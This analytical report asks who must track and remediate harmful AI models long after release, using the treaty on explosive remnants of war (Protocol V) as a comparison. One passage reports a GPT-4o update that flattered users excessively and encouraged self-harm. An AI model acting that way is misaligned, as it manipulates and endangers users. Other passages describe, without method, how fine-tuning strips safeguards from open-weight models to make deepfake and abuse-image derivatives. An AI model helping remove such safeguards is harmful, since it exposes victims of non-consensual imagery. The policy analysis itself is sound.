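# Who must track and remediate AI systems that keep causing harm long after release

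## How AI models are released, copied and changed

An AI model can stay in use, and keep causing harm, for years after its release. Somebody then has to find out where the model has gone, warn the people it may hurt, and repair it or take it out of use. For models that anyone may download, nobody has settled who is responsible for this. States have answered a comparable question for the unexploded shells and bombs that wars leave behind. Protocol V, a treaty they adopted in 2003, requires them to record, mark and clear these remnants. The treaty does not govern AI models, and whether it can serve as a template for rules that do depends first on how models spread after release.

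### Weights, further training and derivatives

A trained model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs the model on examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this until the output is useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Changing the model's weights afterwards is cheap by comparison. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples, and cheaper versions of it adjust only a small set of added numbers. People also compress weights so that a model fits on a laptop, or merge two models into one. The result of any such change is called a derivative.

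The same techniques undo safeguards. A developer that wants its model to refuse certain requests can put a filter around it or train the refusal into the weights. Anyone running the model can leave out the filter, because it is separate software. Trained refusals last a little longer, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to remove them. It also points to a finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards. This makes blame harder to assign, because a person who passes on an unsafe derivative may not have meant to make one.

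Developers release models in two main ways. When a company offers a model as a service, the weights stay on machines it controls, and users send requests over the internet and get output back. The company can keep logs, close accounts, add a filter, or swap in a corrected model for everybody at once. When it offers the weights for download, it has published an open-weight model, and each downloader ends up with a working copy. (Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access in all, including services that let customers fine-tune a model without ever holding its weights.)

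A model can be open-weight without being open source, because the standard definition of open source AI also requires information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included this information. An outsider investigating years later why such a model misbehaves can study its weights, but usually not its training data.

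### Who handles a model on the way

In a hypothetical case, company A trains an image model, adds safeguards against making sexual images of real people, and publishes the weights. B, a hobbyist, removes the safeguards by further training and shares the result under a new name. C, a model-sharing platform, hosts B's version. D, a small firm in another country, builds a photo-editing app on it. Four years after A's release, somebody uses the app to make a fake nude picture of E, who has never heard of A, B, C or D. This is latent harm, meaning harm that appears, or that people trace to its cause, only long after release.

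*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes deepfake apps that put a simple interface on an image model and that people have used to make intimate images without consent, with minors among both the users and the victims.

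A is the developer. Before release, it decides nearly everything, including the training data, the safeguards, the licence and whether to publish at all. After release, it can publish a better version, post a warning or ask platforms to take copies down. It can also look up download totals and find derivatives whose makers publicly say they started from A's model, but it cannot watch the model in use. Tse and colleagues write that developers of open weights can no longer spot patterns of abuse or trace an instance of misuse to its source.

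B, the modifier, knows what changed and why, while A does not. B can delete or correct its own upload, but knows no more than A about what happens to copies. B also matters more than its size suggests. Removing safeguards takes some skill, but Tse and colleagues observe that one capable team can do it once and re-release the result, which people with no skill can then download.

As a store of files, C, the host, can see account names, download counts and whatever description B wrote, and it can require registration for access to the model or delete the page. If C also runs the model on its own machines for customers, it can see and block requests, much as the operator of a closed service can. Licence terms are a weak guide for C because, according to Tse and colleagues, restrictions on an original model do not reliably carry over to uploaded derivatives.

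D, the deployer, has the most direct control over what happens to E. It can log requests and outputs, add a filter, switch to another model or shut down the app. But it may know very little about the model's origins, particularly if B's new name hides the connection to A. The user sees only a text box and a picture. In this case, the user also intends the harm, so cannot be relied on to report it. E has only the picture and perhaps the name of the app.

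A single company often develops, hosts and deploys the model behind a closed AI service. In that case, an injured person who identifies the company has identified everyone who could have acted. Releasing a model's weights openly splits these roles among different parties, often in different countries, which Casper and colleagues say makes it harder to determine who is accountable.

### Why nobody can take weights back

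Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it offered as a service, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which removed the faulty one for everyone. The company also released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million monthly downloads from one platform when Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a replacement and asked people to use it, but it could not have withdrawn the copies they had already downloaded.

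A downloaded model needs no connection to its developer, so a correction reaches only those who hear of it and choose to install it. Some users have good reason not to install it. Solaiman and colleagues list the absence of unexpected version changes as an advantage of running a model on one's own hardware. A firm that has tested its product with one set of weights wants to keep using exactly those weights, even if they have faults.

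Deleting the model from a platform leaves the stored copies alone, and any of their owners can post it again elsewhere. Nor is there a list of those owners, or a point through which all uses pass. The process runs in one direction only: a company can publish a closed model later, but cannot close an open one. (Theft or a leak can have a similar effect without the company deciding anything.)

Withdrawing a released model can partly limit how many people can easily use it, although nobody can get rid of all the copies. Bengio and colleagues describe removal from the big platforms as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Large models are also expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running the largest Llama 3.1 model at home took at least eight specialised processors, worth about $200,000, before the cost of servers. Most people who want a model like that have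 to rent it from a company that runs it, and that company can stop offering it. Small models run on a personal computer, so people can use them without renting.

### How many copies, how many derivatives

Hugging Face is the largest public platform for sharing models. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories, the folders in which people publish weights, on the platform on 28 February 2026. In late October, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960, a net gain of more than two thousand a day.

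Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open-weight models, has the most derivatives. According to Hugging Face's August figures, cited in *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (王, 2026), Qwen had 151,448 derivatives and had been downloaded about 2.045 billion times in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. By the end of November, Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). That fits the rate of 180 to 210 new derivatives a day that Constellation Research quotes from the August report. Alibaba reports higher totals of over 3 billion downloads in six months and more than 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). Part of the gap probably comes from other platforms, such as China's ModelScope, which Hugging Face does not count.

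None of these numbers measures how many people use a model. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, explains why they can overstate or understate use. Automated software tests download the same model repeatedly, which inflates the count, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it from its own machines adds only one. D's app could have a million users and appear in C's count as a single download. The same study excludes re-packaged copies from its counts of derivatives, which is reasonable for measuring innovation, but anyone tracing a fault would want to include them because a re-packaged model has the faults of the original.

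Downloads are also very uneven. According to Hugging Face's summer figures, as relayed in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. There were 2.96 million repositories at the time, so that 1.5% is roughly 44,000, which is still a lot to watch. Among models of known size, those with under a billion weights, which run almost anywhere, made up 83% of all-time downloads. Older models also remain in demand. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) notes that no model from 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded by August, so a four-year gap between A's release and E's injury is quite plausible.

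Some of the popular models are modified versions without the original safeguards. On the October page, an image-model derivative that its uploader had labelled "uncensored" had 2.18 million downloads. The label does not prove that anyone did harm with it, but the download count suggests that B's version could also be shared openly and reach many users.

### What open weights are good for

Any duty placed on A, B, C or D would impose burdens, including on people who do no harm.

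If A faced heavy liability for everything that B and D might do, its safest course would be not to publish the model's weights, and researchers would be affected early. At the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one, 凤凰网 reports. Some research into how models work inside requires the weights, as do some of the most thorough safety tests. Outsiders would also lose the ability to check a developer's claims, or attack a model with the tools real attackers would use, without asking permission.

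Privacy creates a conflict that is harder to resolve. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers and never send a patient's record to another company, but the developer then can't see how the model is used. Having the model report its uses to the developer would help the developer find misuse, but it would remove the hospital's reason for choosing the model.

Open weights also affect competition, because they let small firms build on work they could never have paid for. On one software engineering test that 凤凰网 cites, the open-weight GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average cost of $3.99 each, while the closed Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. A duty with a high fixed cost, such as a yearly audit, is a far greater burden for a small firm than for Alibaba.

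Local adaptation is perhaps the benefit that large companies are least likely to replace. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market. It also cites farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. A rule requiring every deployer to install corrections promptly would also have to work for phones that may be offline.

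These benefits do not justify every release. Bengio and colleagues say the benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, but warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up. Because of these benefits, any proposed duty should be judged by both how much it would protect E and how much it would burden the broadcaster, the hospital and the researcher.

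Suppose D closes its app on the day E complains. E's picture may already be circulating. B's version is still on C's platform and on the disks of everyone who downloaded it, and other apps may be running on it under other names. Which of A, B, C and D must find those copies, warn the people still exposed to them, and repair the harm?

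## How Protocol V divides the work of clearing up after war

Wars raise a physical version of this question. An army fires shells into a valley, and some fail to explode. Years after the army leaves, a farmer's plough hits one. The army fired the shell, a factory made it, and the government that now controls the valley could have searched the land. Protocol V sets out, at least on paper, which of them must clear the valley, which must help, and which has no obligation.

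### Why states made the treaty, and who has joined

Munitions fail often, and the ones that fail stay dangerous for a long time. *Mine Action and the Implementation of CCW Protocol V* (2008), a handbook from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), gives failure rates from 1 or 2% to 30 or 40%, depending on a weapon's age, design, storage and use. It cites Polish military figures of 4,094 people killed and 8,774 injured by unexploded munitions in Poland between 1944 and 1989. In Laos, there were some 11,000 victims of remnants between 1973 and 1997, more than 30% of them children. Even where nothing explodes, families may stop farming land they suspect is dangerous. A survey in 2002 and 2003 found remnants in at least 82 countries.

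States negotiated the protocol in those same two years and adopted it on 28 November 2003, according to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty with separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. Adoption only fixed the text, and each state then had to decide whether to join. The protocol entered into force on 12 November 2006.

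Of the 128 states in the parent convention, 99 are members of Protocol V (Abubakar and Bilgeri, *Report on the 2025 Meeting of Experts*, 2025). They include most of the big military powers and arms producers. India and Germany joined in 2005, France in 2006, Russia in 2008, the United States in 2009, China in 2010 and the United Kingdom in May 2024, according to the United Nations' *Final document* (2025), the record of the November 2025 annual conference. Israel, Türkiye, Iran, Egypt and North Korea are not members, though Israel and Türkiye attended that conference as observers.

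Membership is much lower among the countries where wars are now being fought. Alongside its statement of 19 November, *Explosive remnants of war continue to kill and maim civilians* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross lists its key operations as Ukraine, Israel and the occupied territories, Lebanon, Yemen, Sudan, Somalia, Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Myanmar. Of the governments of those places, only Ukraine and the State of Palestine were on the 2025 membership list, although some outside powers fighting there, such as Russia, were on it too. Israel has not joined, so the treaty does not oblige it to help clear what its forces have fired in Gaza.

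### What counts as a remnant

Article 2 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* defines these remnants as unexploded ordnance and abandoned explosive ordnance. Explosive ordnance means "conventional munitions containing explosives", such as shells, bombs and grenades, but not mines or booby traps, which another protocol of the same convention covers.

A munition counts as unexploded ordnance only if someone primed, fused, armed or otherwise prepared it for use, and then used it in an armed conflict. It also "should have exploded but failed to do so", which means it must have malfunctioned. A shell that explodes on a school does terrible harm, and other laws of war may apply to it, but it leaves no remnant in this sense because it worked. A mine that nobody has stepped on yet is also working as its makers intended, which may make its exclusion easier to understand.

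Abandoned explosive ordnance is ordnance that nobody used during the conflict, that a party to the conflict left behind or dumped, and that is "no longer under control" of that party. It may be in perfect working order, and it need not have been armed. GICHD explains that it can be a single hand grenade or an entire depot, and that the definition applies whether the party left it on purpose or forgot it. A guarded warehouse full of old shells may be a serious hazard, but the shells are not remnants while the army that owns them still controls them.

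The treaty covers only land and internal waters, so it does not apply to a bomb on the seabed off the coast. It also excludes shells left over from a training exercise, because there was no armed conflict. GICHD gives the example of Albania in 1997, when crowds looted ammunition stores during civil unrest and some of the contents exploded. Remnants already in the ground when a state joined come under a separate, weaker arrangement.

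### Who must clear, and who must help

The first paragraph of Article 3 divides the work. Suppose country X invades country Y, and the two armies shell each other across a valley in Y. X then withdraws and the war ends, leaving unexploded shells from both sides in the fields.

Y now controls the valley, so Y must clear it. Y must remove X's shells as well as its own, because the duty covers all explosive remnants in territory a state controls. The duty applies regardless of who started the war or whether either side fired unlawfully. Y has to survey the threat and decide which places to deal with first, giving priority to those that pose a serious humanitarian risk. It must then mark the remnants and clear, remove or destroy them, and it must find the resources for the work.

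X used some of the ordnance but does not control the valley, so it must help Y, but only "where feasible". It can provide money, equipment, technical advice or people, either directly or through a third party that both accept, such as the United Nations. The article sets no formula for X's share, no minimum sum and no deadline, and it does not oblige X to send anyone into the valley.

If X had stayed and occupied the valley, X would have to clear everything there, including the shells that Y fired in defending its own land, and Y would have to help where feasible. The primary duty falls on whoever controls the land, even if someone else legally owns it, so it can move during a war as the front line moves. Because the protocol also applies to civil wars, the duty can fall on a rebel force that holds territory.

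This arrangement makes practical sense. Whoever controls the valley can enter it, close roads, talk to the farmers and keep people out of a dangerous field. A foreign army would need permission to do any of this, and Y may not want X's soldiers back. If X were the main party responsible, the field would also stay uncleared if X refused to cooperate or its government had collapsed. Because responsibility follows control, there is nearly always a party responsible for the clearance.

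The arrangement can also be deeply unfair. Y may be a poor country that did not want the war, yet it has to pay to clean up after an invasion. X knows what it fired and where, but it can decide for itself that helping is not feasible. Under the treaty, X must also hand over information and other states should contribute, which makes the arrangement somewhat fairer, but these duties are weaker than Y's duty to clear.

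The wording also leaves a smaller gap. The duty to assist applies to "a user of explosive ordnance which has become explosive remnants of war", but abandoned ordnance is, by definition, ordnance that nobody used in the conflict. On a literal reading, an army that leaves a depot behind when it goes home has no duty to assist under this paragraph, although it must still record and report what it left. GICHD reads the duty more broadly, as a duty to help remove the remnants for which a state is responsible. That reading is probably closer to what the negotiators wanted, but the text does not fully support it.

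The other tasks in the protocol follow a similar pattern, in which control, past use and ability to pay each bring a different duty.

| Task | Who must do it | Words that limit the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear remnants (Article 3) | Whoever controls the territory | "as soon as feasible", once active hostilities have ended |
| Help with clearing (Article 3) | A user that does not control the territory | "where feasible" |
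| Record what was fired or abandoned (Article 4) | Every member state and every party to the conflict | "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable" |
| Pass the records on (Article 4) | Whoever used or abandoned the ordnance | "as far as practicable", "legitimate security interests" |
| Protect and warn civilians (Article 5) | Whoever controls the territory | "all feasible precautions" |
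| Help other states with clearance and victims (Article 8) | Any member state | "in a position to do so" |
| Prevent future remnants (Article 9) | Every member state | "is encouraged" |

### How much the qualifiers take away

Almost every duty in the protocol has a softening phrase attached, but some of these phrases weaken the duty more than others. "As soon as feasible", in the duty to clear, affects when Y must act. Y can say that it lacks the money or the trained people this year, but it will still have the duty next year. "Where feasible", in the duty to assist, affects whether X owes anything, because X can comply by doing nothing if assistance is not feasible.

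The treaty also doesn't define "feasible" for this purpose. Article 5 defines it only for precautions that protect civilians, which are feasible if they are "practicable or practicably possible", given all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. That is not very precise, but it makes humanitarian need part of the assessment, which Article 3 does not do for X's money or equipment.

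The exception for "legitimate security interests" lets a state withhold records it would otherwise have to pass on. Some secrecy is justified, because a list of targets, weapon types and quantities could reveal to an enemy how an army fights and what it has left. But the state itself decides what to withhold, and the treaty appoints nobody to check that decision. The phrase "in a position to do so" creates a similar problem. A rich state that gives nothing can say that it was not in a position to give, and there is no income level or contribution scale against which to test the claim.

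The treaty had to allow some flexibility. Deminers cannot work on an active front line, and a country whose economy has just collapsed cannot clear thousands of square kilometres in a year. An absolute duty would put such a country in breach from the first day. The soft wording may also have helped to bring in the United States, Russia, China and India. Without them, the treaty would cover far fewer of the munitions that people fire. But the wording also lets a state do very little and still argue that it complied.

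The detailed instructions are even less binding, because they are in a Technical Annex of "suggested best practice" that members carry out "on a voluntary basis". Its three parts cover records, warnings and marking, and prevention. For instance, Article 4 requires states to record information, but the list of what to record (the areas targeted, the number and type of munitions, the probable location of duds) is in the annex, to which Article 4 says states "should have regard". A state that kept vague records would be ignoring the annex but might not be breaking the treaty.

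### What manufacturers owe

The factory in the valley example has no duty under Protocol V. The protocol puts obligations on states and on parties to an armed conflict, and a company is normally neither.

The third part of the annex does cover manufacturing. It recommends production processes designed for the greatest reliability, certified quality control, and live-fire tests under a range of conditions. Better production would mean fewer duds, but the recommendations are for "States producing or procuring explosive ordnance". A government can turn them into contract terms or national law for its suppliers, and the supplier then owes the duty to that government. If the government does nothing, the manufacturer of a shell with a 30% failure rate owes nothing under the treaty to Y or to the farmer.

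The treaty's omission of weapons factories does not by itself excuse AI developers. In war, a factory makes the weapon and an army later decides to fire it or leave it behind, but a company that trains a model and publishes the weights fills both roles.

### Consultation in place of enforcement

Article 11, "Compliance", requires each member to issue suitable instructions to its armed forces and agencies and to train their personnel. Members also undertake to consult and cooperate with each other to resolve problems of interpretation and application, directly or through the UN Secretary-General or other international procedures.

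The protocol creates no inspectorate, court or procedure for investigating complaints, and it sets no penalty for failing to clear or to help. If Y believes that X could easily help, Y can only raise the matter with X directly or before the other members at their annual conference, where X also has a seat.

The conference gets its information from reports that governments write about themselves. Abubakar and Bilgeri describe annual reporting as an obligation under Article 10, though the article mentions national reporting only in a list of the conference's work. Members have since built on this provision with tools that include a database of reports and a guide with a checklist of questions. But nobody has the job of going to a country and checking whether its report is true.

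### What the reporting record shows

In an average year, about 60% of members have submitted a report. For 2024, Abubakar and Bilgeri counted 59 reports from the 99 members. Seventeen states have reported every year since they joined, and 41 others have done so at least half the time. Another 17 have reported less than half the time, six of them only once. The remaining 24 have never reported.

Reminders seem to have had a limited effect. According to the United Nations (2012), the reporting rate rose each year from 2009 to 2011, passing 60% and coming close to 70%. The official in charge of reporting wrote to every member that had not submitted a report, and then met with them. According to the United Nations' *Final document* (2014), that year's annual conference ordered more follow-up with states that had never reported and simplified the reporting form by merging two of its parts. More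 than a decade later, the rate is about the same as in 2011, although the larger membership submits more reports in total.

Whether a state files a report is weak evidence of whether it has met its duties. The Holy See reported in 2014, 2023 and 2025, though it presumably had little to clear. Afghanistan, which GICHD named among the most heavily affected places in the world, did not report in any of those years, though it joined only in 2017. The figures measure whether states file reports, not how much land they have cleared or whether users of munitions have helped the countries where those munitions landed.

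Help sometimes arrives, though the treaty may not be the reason. Abubakar and Bilgeri describe an Australian-backed project to resurface the airport on Nauru, during which experts safely removed three live munitions, including two 500-pound bombs. Australia is a member of Protocol V and Nauru is not, but Australia has its own reasons for supporting its Pacific neighbours and might well have paid for the work without any treaty.

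### What the annual conferences have decided

Conference decisions have mostly encouraged members to act. At a two-day meeting in 2014, members agreed, among other things, to look for ways to improve the information that users of munitions pass on and to exchange experience of the hardest clearance work, such as in deserts. The United Nations' *Final document* (2023) records more cautious results from a one-day meeting. Members should continue to share good practice on recording, but only voluntarily and "subject to national policies on the protection of sensitive information". They should also continue to encourage more reporting.

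Disputes about compliance arose in 2023, but members could not agree on what to record about them. The conference's president therefore circulated a summary in his own name, stating that it committed neither the conference nor any member (United Nations, 2023). This recorded the disagreement without anyone having to decide who was right.

The conference of 10 November 2025 failed to adopt an agenda or confirm its rules of procedure, because both required consensus. It did not consider the report by Abubakar and Bilgeri, which therefore has no official status. Members still approved cost estimates, a provisional agenda for 2026 and a list of topics for the next experts' meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025), from a group that monitors disarmament talks, describes a wider problem in the parent convention, where some states have used procedural arguments to prevent debates on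 substance. A system that relies on consultation is especially vulnerable to this because it has no other mechanism to use when talks are blocked.

### Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine is a test of this division of duties. Ukraine joined the protocol in 2005 and Russia in 2008, so both had accepted the same rules before the fighting started. Ukraine (2023) says that Russia began contaminating Ukrainian territory in 2014 and that the contamination worsened sharply after the full-scale invasion.

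Ukraine's *Working Paper* (2025) gives a preliminary estimate of 136,952 square kilometres that may contain explosive ordnance, an area slightly larger than Greece. The government had cleared about 158 square kilometres by the end of October 2025, and had found and destroyed more than a million explosive items. Since the full-scale invasion, mines and explosive remnants had killed or wounded 1,345 people, 136 of them children. Farmers were the largest group of civilian victims that Ukraine identified.

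The figure for area includes sea, which the protocol does not cover, and surveys will probably show that some of the suspected land is safe. The casualty figure includes people injured by mines and booby traps, which come under other rules. Ukraine's claim that Russia has violated Protocol V is hard to match to a particular article, because most of the conduct that the paper describes concerns the use of mines, cluster munitions and drones, whereas the protocol is mainly about what happens to munitions afterwards.

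The timing of the duties is an even bigger obstacle. Under Article 3, a party must clear the land it controls, and help clear the land it does not, "after the cessation of active hostilities". By Ukraine's count, Russia launched more than 1,500 attack drones and 1,170 guided bombs in the week from 27 October to 2 November 2025. With hostilities still active, Russia could argue that it did not yet owe Ukraine any help with clearance. The treaty does not define when hostilities cease, or whether they can cease in one region while they continue in another. Russia's duty to pass on its records also waits for the end of hostilities, but the duties to keep records and to protect civilians in territory that a party controls apply during hostilities too.

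Ukraine clears its own side of the front line, before Protocol V strictly requires it to, and gets help from states that did not fire the munitions. More than 70 countries and international organisations supported a conference on the subject in Tokyo in October 2025. Russia is responsible for clearing the land it occupies, including of Ukrainian shells, because it controls that land. If Russia still held the land once hostilities ended, Ukraine would have to help clear it where feasible. It is hard to imagine either government asking the other for that help, although the protocol would let them ask through the United Nations.

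Russia has made accusations too, arguing in a paper circulated by the United Nations (2023) that German-made AT-2 mines used by Ukrainian forces endanger civilians because even the button on a passer-by's clothes can set them off. In another paper published by the United Nations (2023), it described its military engineers teaching schoolchildren what to do when they find explosives, and pointed to its regular reports under Protocol V. Russia did submit reports in both 2023 and 2025, while Ukraine was missing from the list of reporting states in 2023 but on it in 2025. These reports are the only measure of compliance that members collect every year, and by that measure Russia had the better record.

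## When a released AI system counts as a remnant

Protocol V defines a remnant before it requires anyone to clear one. Rules for AI models would also have to start with a definition, because people have published millions of models and most of them will never hurt anybody. A duty to track down every old model would mainly burden people like the East African farmers with their cassava app.

### From shells to weights

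Under the treaty, a munition can become a remnant if it fails to explode when it should, or if its owner leaves it behind and no longer controls it.

The AI counterpart of the dud is a model with a latent defect, a fault that was in the weights at release but that nobody noticed. For example, a model that reads X-rays might overlook a certain fracture in small children, and doctors might not discover this until three years later. Like a dud, the model didn't work as intended, and the people near it can't tell by looking. The parallel is imperfect because a dud is dangerous after failing to do the harm its user intended, while the model's developer never intended any harm.

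An AI system can resemble an abandoned shell even if it has no faults. A developer gives up control of the copies when it publishes a model's weights. It can also keep control but stop exercising it, for instance by leaving a model running on its servers after dissolving the team that handled complaints.

An AI remnant is a model that is still in circulation and able to do harm, and that its developer has stopped either controlling or looking after. Looking after a model means reading reports of harm and responding with a warning, a corrected version or a request to take copies down. Even if a developer keeps issuing corrections for its open-weight model, the faulty copies still in use are remnants because it no longer controls them, just as shells left in a valley are remnants while deminers are still clearing them.

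A model with a latent defect is just a faulty product, not a remnant, while its developer controls and maintains it, because the developer can still correct it. This definition is narrower than the treaty's, under which a dud is a remnant no matter who holds it.

"Able to do harm" also needs a threshold, because almost any language model can do some harm, such as writing a cruel letter. The treaty did not need one because every live shell can kill. A sensible threshold is serious harm that the model either causes or makes much easier to commit. A model can be a remnant before anyone knows that it meets this threshold, just as a buried shell is one before anyone finds it. But a duty to act can reasonably begin only when somebody has evidence.

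### Misuse and old age

People can badly misuse a model that is not a remnant. In late December 2025, users of a closed image-editing service began making intimate pictures of people without their consent. At the peak, the service produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The company that ran it could have blocked the requests or switched off the feature at any moment, so the model was not a remnant. A model can also be a remnant before anybody has misused it, because the term describes the model's condition rather than what people do with it.

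A system's age also doesn't determine whether it is a remnant. The treaty sets no minimum age, so a shell that failed to explode an hour ago is already unexploded ordnance. A dangerous model can likewise become a remnant on the day its developer publishes it, while a ten-year-old model that runs on a company's own servers, with staff who answer complaints, is not a remnant.

### Hard cases

People sometimes discover that a model is dangerous only after its release. Kamachee and colleagues describe a large public collection of images for training AI that appeared in March 2022. In December 2023, a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and its maintainers published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, developers had trained image models on the original collection, and those models are still in common use. Cleaning the collection did not change them. If the abuse material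 made it easier for a model to produce abusive images, that model had a latent defect from the start. Tse and colleagues advise developers to suspend the release of any model that crosses a line of unacceptable risk. For a model found only after release to have crossed that line, they can recommend only a response by the wider ecosystem.

**A derivative without its safeguards.** Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. These derivatives resemble abandoned ordnance more than duds, because they do exactly what their modifiers wanted. The original developer could have foreseen the loss of its safeguards, since further training is a known way to remove them. The developer does not control the derivatives, and the modifier controls only the upload page, so they are remnants if they can do serious harm. The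 modifier's intent affects who should answer for them, but not whether the copies stay in circulation.

An old model in a device that nobody updates can be a remnant. Suppose a toy company stops updating a doll with a small speech model after two years, and the model occasionally encourages a child to do something dangerous. This is probably the closest AI equivalent of a forgotten ammunition depot. It may also be one of the easier remnants to deal with, because a doll has a manufacturer, a product number and a physical location. The company that trained the speech model may have published a better version, but that doesn't help if the doll can't receive it. If the old model merely mishears children, the doll is outdated but not a remnant.

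**A maintained chatbot whose psychological harm shows late.** Suppose researchers find that people who confided in a popular chatbot every day for five years became more isolated as a result. This would be latent harm, possibly on a scale that few remnants could match, but the chatbot would not be a remnant. The company still controls the weights and can change the model, as OpenAI did when it reversed its faulty GPT-4o update. In the treaty's terms, this is like the guarded warehouse. The company would still be responsible, but under ordinary rules for products and services, which fit the case better than rules for things nobody controls. If the company later retired the model and published the weights, the copies would be remnants with a known fault. The users' isolation might well outlast any correction to the model, but clearing remnants would not provide the care, and perhaps compensation,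 that those users need.

**An agent that somebody left running** can reasonably be treated as a remnant for as long as nobody who could stop it is watching it. An agent is a program in which a model takes a series of actions, such as sending emails or placing orders, without a person approving each one. A small firm might set one up to advise customers and then go out of business while the agent keeps sending out wrong advice. This case stretches the definition of a remnant, because the firm deployed the model but did not train it. Somebody can usually stop such an agent. Whoever owns the computer it runs on, or bills for it, can shut it down, and if the agent relies on a closed model, the company behind the model can cut off its access.

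### Evidence that the harm lasts

The best numbers are on deepfakes, realistic fake pictures or videos of real people. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied the models people use to make them. For ethical reasons, they generated no pictures and instead relied on the names, labels, descriptions and download counts that two hosting sites publish.

On one site, the researchers collected every model that its uploader had labelled as depicting a celebrity. There were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. Uploaders applied the label loosely, since at least one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on social media. The researchers then classified by hand 15,349 derivatives of two well-known families of image models from both sites. They judged that 2,083 were for making pictures of identifiable people, 96%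 of them women. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent.

These figures include only public models, so they leave out any that people share privately. They may also overstate the harm, because people who download a model may not make deepfakes with it, and a picture of a celebrity need not be sexual. Half of the 2,804 people who had uploaded celebrity models had uploaded just one, and probably few of them are maintaining it. Models can stay in demand for years. An image model from 2022 still had over 3 million downloads a month on one platform when Hawkins and colleagues wrote, more than two years later.

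Kamachee and colleagues counted how often ten families of open-weight video models, all popular in October 2025, appeared in searches for adult and for ordinary content on six discussion forums, a hosting site and an archive of that site. They used adult content as a proxy for non-consensual content, which they could not count directly. A few families accounted for most of the adult content. On the hosting site, a single family accounted for 94% of the adult videos, but also for 91% of the ordinary ones, so it was the most used family there for both kinds of video.

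Kamachee and colleagues' comparison of three generations of image models from one developer is more informative about lasting harm. The developer trained the first generation, from 2022, on web data with little filtering. It removed adult images from the training data for the second, a few months later. After users complained, it appears to have put them back for the third, in 2023. The researchers found 37,075 derivatives labeled as adult on one hosting site for the first generation, 186 for the second and 19,015 for the third. Years after its release, the first generation still had almost twice as many adult derivatives on the site as the third.

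The drop to 186 adult derivatives exaggerates the effect of filtering, because people largely ignored the filtered model for all purposes. The first generation had 49 adult derivatives for every 100 ordinary ones and the second had 20, which implies that people made only about 900 ordinary derivatives of the second generation, against roughly 75,000 of the first. Kamachee and colleagues note that technical changes and users' tastes may also have contributed to the drop. Even so, the ratio of adult to ordinary derivatives fell by more than half, and the effect of a decision the developer made before release was still visible in the counts years later.

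The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025, according to its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025, which is nearly three times as many per month. Children in Britain can ask a service to block explicit images of themselves, and by early October they had reported more faked images in 2026 than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

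The IWF adds that AI-generated material is still a small share of all the abuse imagery it handles. Its totals also depend on where its analysts look, and they don't show which models made the images. Casper and colleagues found that open-weight derivatives are the most common tools for making such images, so some very likely come from models that nobody looks after. But the rise could still come largely from new models.

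### Where the likeness fails

A dangerous model, unlike an unexploded shell, may also be useful to many people. Hawkins and colleagues classified 10,991 derivatives of the older image family, and about nine in ten showed no sign of being for deepfakes or sexual content, though some uploaders probably hid their purpose. A farmer loses nothing when a shell is destroyed, but removing that family from every platform would take a working tool from everyone who uses it for other purposes. The treaty's assumption that people should get rid of a remnant once they find it therefore does not apply to released models.

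A shell also lies in one place, and Protocol V gives the main duty to clear it to whoever controls that land. If a model is stored on disks in ninety countries, no single party controls all the territory where it sits. No state could clear it by searching its own territory, even if it had the right to search every disk there.

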